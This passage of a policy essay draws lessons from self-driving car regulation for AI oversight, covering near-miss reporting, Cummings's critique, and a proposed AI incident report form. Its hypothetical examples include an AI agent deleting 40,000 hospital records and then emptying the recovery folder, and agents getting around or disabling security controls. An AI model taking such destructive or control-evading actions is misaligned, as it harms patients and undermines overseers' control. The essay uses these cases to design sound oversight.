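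Regulators may still be able to act on the websites where deepfakes spread. The same study found that incidents fell sharply after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020, but it found no comparable benefit from later laws and international declarations. This evidence is weak because the database had fewer than one deepfake incident a month around the time of TikTok's change. Still, when a model's developer can't block harmful material, it makes sense to look for other companies that can.

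The case for testing before release is also stronger when a model can't be recalled. A developer that publishes a dangerous model can't correct the mistake by publishing a safer one, because people can keep using the old version.

### Comparing AI with people

Human drivers provide a demanding benchmark for automated vehicles. In Scientific American's *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, the transport engineer Steven Shladover calculated that Americans have one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving and one injury crash per 61,000 hours. Few of the jobs that people give to AI models have a similar benchmark. For example, hospitals probably don't record how often their clerks delete the wrong file, although they could.

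Any claim that a general-purpose model is "safer than a human" is weaker without data on how well people do the same work. Even for driving, Waymo and independent researchers used human benchmarks for San Francisco that differed fivefold. The case for collecting usage data depends less on a human benchmark, because a regulator can compare one version of a model with the next without one.

### Failures too large to learn from

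Regulators have learned about automated vehicles from many crashes, most of them small. Learning from accidents won't work if one failure of an AI model could kill thousands of people. A clean record is also weak evidence that such a failure is unlikely. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to show with 95 percent confidence that the annual risk was below 1 percent.

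This is the most serious objection to copying the American vehicle system, which relies on finding faults after release. It makes testing before deployment and reporting near misses more important. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

NHTSA declined to collect reports of near misses for vehicles, but that decision would be much harder to defend for advanced AI. If an AI agent gets around a security control without causing damage, regulators would want to know before another agent does the same and causes harm. Near-miss reports won't reveal every danger, since a catastrophe could begin with a failure that nobody has seen in a milder form.

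### Uses that nobody planned

Waymo decides on which streets and in what weather its cars may drive, whereas people use the same chatbot for help with homework, legal questions and chest pain. London and Danks observed that vehicle regulation tests performance in well-defined contexts, and that no regulatory system could assess how a machine handles the vague or unknown contexts that human drivers manage. This problem is far larger for a model that accepts almost any request.

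A permit for a general-purpose model would therefore have to be very broad or leave out most of what people do with it. Permits make more sense for particular uses. If a hospital gives an agent access to patient records but doesn't allow it to delete them, the hospital's software can enforce that limit much as a robotaxi's software keeps it within its service area.

Some users also want the model to cause harm. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify the trends in AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't report their attempts. Companies' usage data would help only if the companies could recognize the attacks, so regulators would also need evidence from victims and security researchers.

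### Cummings's case for stronger oversight

Missy Cummings, an automation researcher who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, drew five lessons for AI from self-driving cars. She set them out in 2023 in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*:

- Automation moves human error from the driver to the people who write the software.
- AI fails in ways that are hard to predict.
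- Statistical guesses are no substitute for judgment in unfamiliar situations.
- AI needs constant maintenance.
- Failures can disrupt the wider system around the AI.

Cummings opposed a ban or a pause. She wanted regulators to set operating limits, issue permits and hire more people who understand the technology.

Her point about maintenance has held up well. In March 2023 a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The software had also rejected correct data from the car's laser sensors. Waymo's later trouble with school buses began with a software update, which suggests that maintenance can create faults as well as prevent them.

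The point about wider disruption may apply even more strongly to general-purpose AI. Cummings described a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company. If thousands of businesses rely on one model, a bad update could interrupt all of them on the same day.

Her third lesson has held up less well. She argued that neural networks struggle with basic operations when the world doesn't match their training data, and that self-driving cars had roughly twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars now have 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes per mile than human drivers. They still make strange mistakes, but they evidently don't need human judgment to be safer on average. She also contrasted language models, which "may give you nonsense", with cars, which can kill, but that contrast has weakened now that companies let models act on their own.

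Her case for oversight doesn't depend on that lesson, because faults that are hard to predict are a good reason for outside checks even when a system performs well overall. But her proposal for operating limits is easier to apply to an agent with one job than to the model inside it.

### Did caution cost lives?

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw nearly the opposite conclusion in R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026). In 2017 Congress considered two bills to create a national framework for automated vehicles and passed neither. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that opponents of the bills weren't to blame for all of these deaths, but believe earlier deployment would have saved many lives. They call the victims of excessive caution an "invisible graveyard" and fear that the more than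 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country will lead to the same mistake.

They are right that delaying a technology does harm when it is safer than what it replaces. But the number of road deaths is a poor measure of that harm. Suppose the bills had led robotaxis to replace 2.7 billion miles of human driving by 2024, about ten times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. At 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles, those miles of human driving would have involved 30 to 38 deaths. Preventing all of them would have reduced total road deaths by about 0.01 percent.

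The benefit would have been larger for injuries. If the same fleet had matched Waymo's recent record, it would have avoided about 8,400 injury crashes. Early experience might also have helped companies expand faster later.

That assumes the cars of 2018 were as safe as Waymo's are now. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg that year, and in 2022 the GW Regulatory Studies Center still described reliable self-driving cars as a future prospect. Companies could already self-certify robotaxis built from ordinary cars, so the technology was probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of a new law.

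Frazier and Thierer want "real-world results, not speculative fears" to guide policy. That is a strong argument for mandatory reporting. Waymo has to report its crashes and chooses to publish its mileage, so people can be confident that its cars cause fewer injuries. No AI company publishes an equivalent record for a general-purpose model. Yet Frazier and Thierer want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models, which could remove some of the few reporting duties that exist. Their principle also can't guide policy on a catastrophe that has never happened, because there would be no results to examine until after it occurred.

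### Borrowing from aviation and medicine

Several researchers look beyond cars for a model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by adopting two principles from aviation: reports would be separate from legal liability, and an independent body would investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which NASA collects confidential reports for the aviation regulator.

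Confidential reporting would suit an engineer who notices a near miss and fears being blamed. The protection should not extend to false reports such as Cruise's.

The case for independent investigators is stronger. After Joshua Brown died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, the Florida Highway Patrol blamed the driver of the truck across the road, and NHTSA concluded that Brown was also at fault. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* (2018), only the NTSB recognized what was new about the crash. Even its investigators could establish only that the car had failed to detect the truck, not why. Investigators of a language model might do better, because they could run the same request many times and vary one detail at a time, but only if the company had kept the exact version of the model.

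Medicine resembles AI more closely in another respect, because doctors give one drug to many different patients and a side effect can look like an ordinary illness. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI that draws on healthcare and transportation, since many risks appear only after deployment. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, warns that health agencies and organizations collected data on AI incidents inconsistently because they had no common framework. Europe and California already define reportable AI incidents differently, and New York will add a shorter reporting deadline in January 2027.

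A common reporting form would help, but its designers first have to decide what it is for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing such a system. NHTSA designed its crash reports to find hazards, and people then used them to compare companies. Regulators who want to do both should collect detailed reports of serious or unusual incidents, along with regular figures on use and common failures.

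### A design for an AI incident report

The invented entries in the form below use the earlier example of a hospital's AI agent that deletes 40,000 patient records while clearing duplicate files. The last column gives the failure with vehicles that justifies each field.

| Field | Example entry | What went wrong with vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Report number and stage | Initial report, with updates to follow under the same number | Investigators sometimes mistook duplicate reports for separate crashes |
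| Dates | Deletion on Friday, hospital's email on Monday, safety team informed on Thursday | Tesla's late reports raised the question of when its deadline had started |
| How the company found out | The hospital's email, after internal monitoring raised no alarm | Ford learned of a fatal crash from social media |
| Version | The exact model, instructions, tools and safety filters | The public often can't see which software version was involved |
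| Use at the time | Clearing duplicates, the job the company advertised | Companies can keep secret whether a car was within its design conditions |
| Human role | Nobody had to approve the deletion | A remote worker gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus |
| Events before, during and after | The agent deleted the records and then emptied the recovery folder | Cruise left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian |
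| Actual and possible harm | Emergency department closed for six hours, no known injuries, deaths possible | Federal crash reports exclude dangerous driving that hits nothing |
| Cause | The agent misread "duplicate" (estimated) | Similar mistakes by Waymo's cars had different causes |
| Evidence | Complete log and a saved copy of the model version | Tesla said it couldn't find crash data that an expert later recovered |
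| Remedy and test | A person must now approve deletions, with test results due in 30 days | Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after an update |
| Exposure | 200,000 tasks last month in which this version could delete files | NHTSA doesn't collect mileage with crash reports |
| Approval | An engineer who has read the log | A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted Cruise's report |

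Companies should submit the exposure figure every month, even if they have no incidents. Otherwise regulators would have usage data only for the systems that failed.

The form's field on how the system was used will probably cause the most arguments, because a company can reduce its embarrassment by blaming the user. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sensibly counts a case as misuse only if someone used the system in a way that didn't fit the purpose the provider presented. The form should quote what the company told its customers. Misuse should not excuse the company from reporting, just as foreseeable misuse by drivers didn't spare Tesla the Autopilot recall.

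The company should have to say whether the cause is known, estimated or unknown, as Sidhu and colleagues recommend for initial reports. Otherwise, an early guess can become the official explanation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites two accidents that involved the same automated vehicle and similar harm, one after unexpected braking and the other after a misidentified stop sign. A form that recorded only the harm would have made them look like the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) requires information about how an agent failed, which general incident databases treat as optional or leave out.

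An incident report should cover events until someone has brought the system under control. Bauranov's article in Issues in Science and Technology describes robotaxis that made a collision worse by driving on, and an AI agent can likewise make its own mistake worse by trying to repair it.

Filling in this form for every bad chatbot answer would be impractical. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours. At that rate, reporting the estimated 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 would take 8 million hours, or a year's work for about 4,000 people. Companies should therefore use the full form only for deaths, serious injuries, major losses and a short list of near misses, such as an agent disabling a security control. For common harms, they could report monthly rates from random samples checked by outside reviewers.

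The public version should include every field, with only personal data, security weaknesses and genuine trade secrets redacted. The AI company also shouldn't be the only one able to start a report. In this example, the hospital knows which patients were affected and the company knows what the agent did, so either should be able to start the report, and the regulator should then require the other to complete it.
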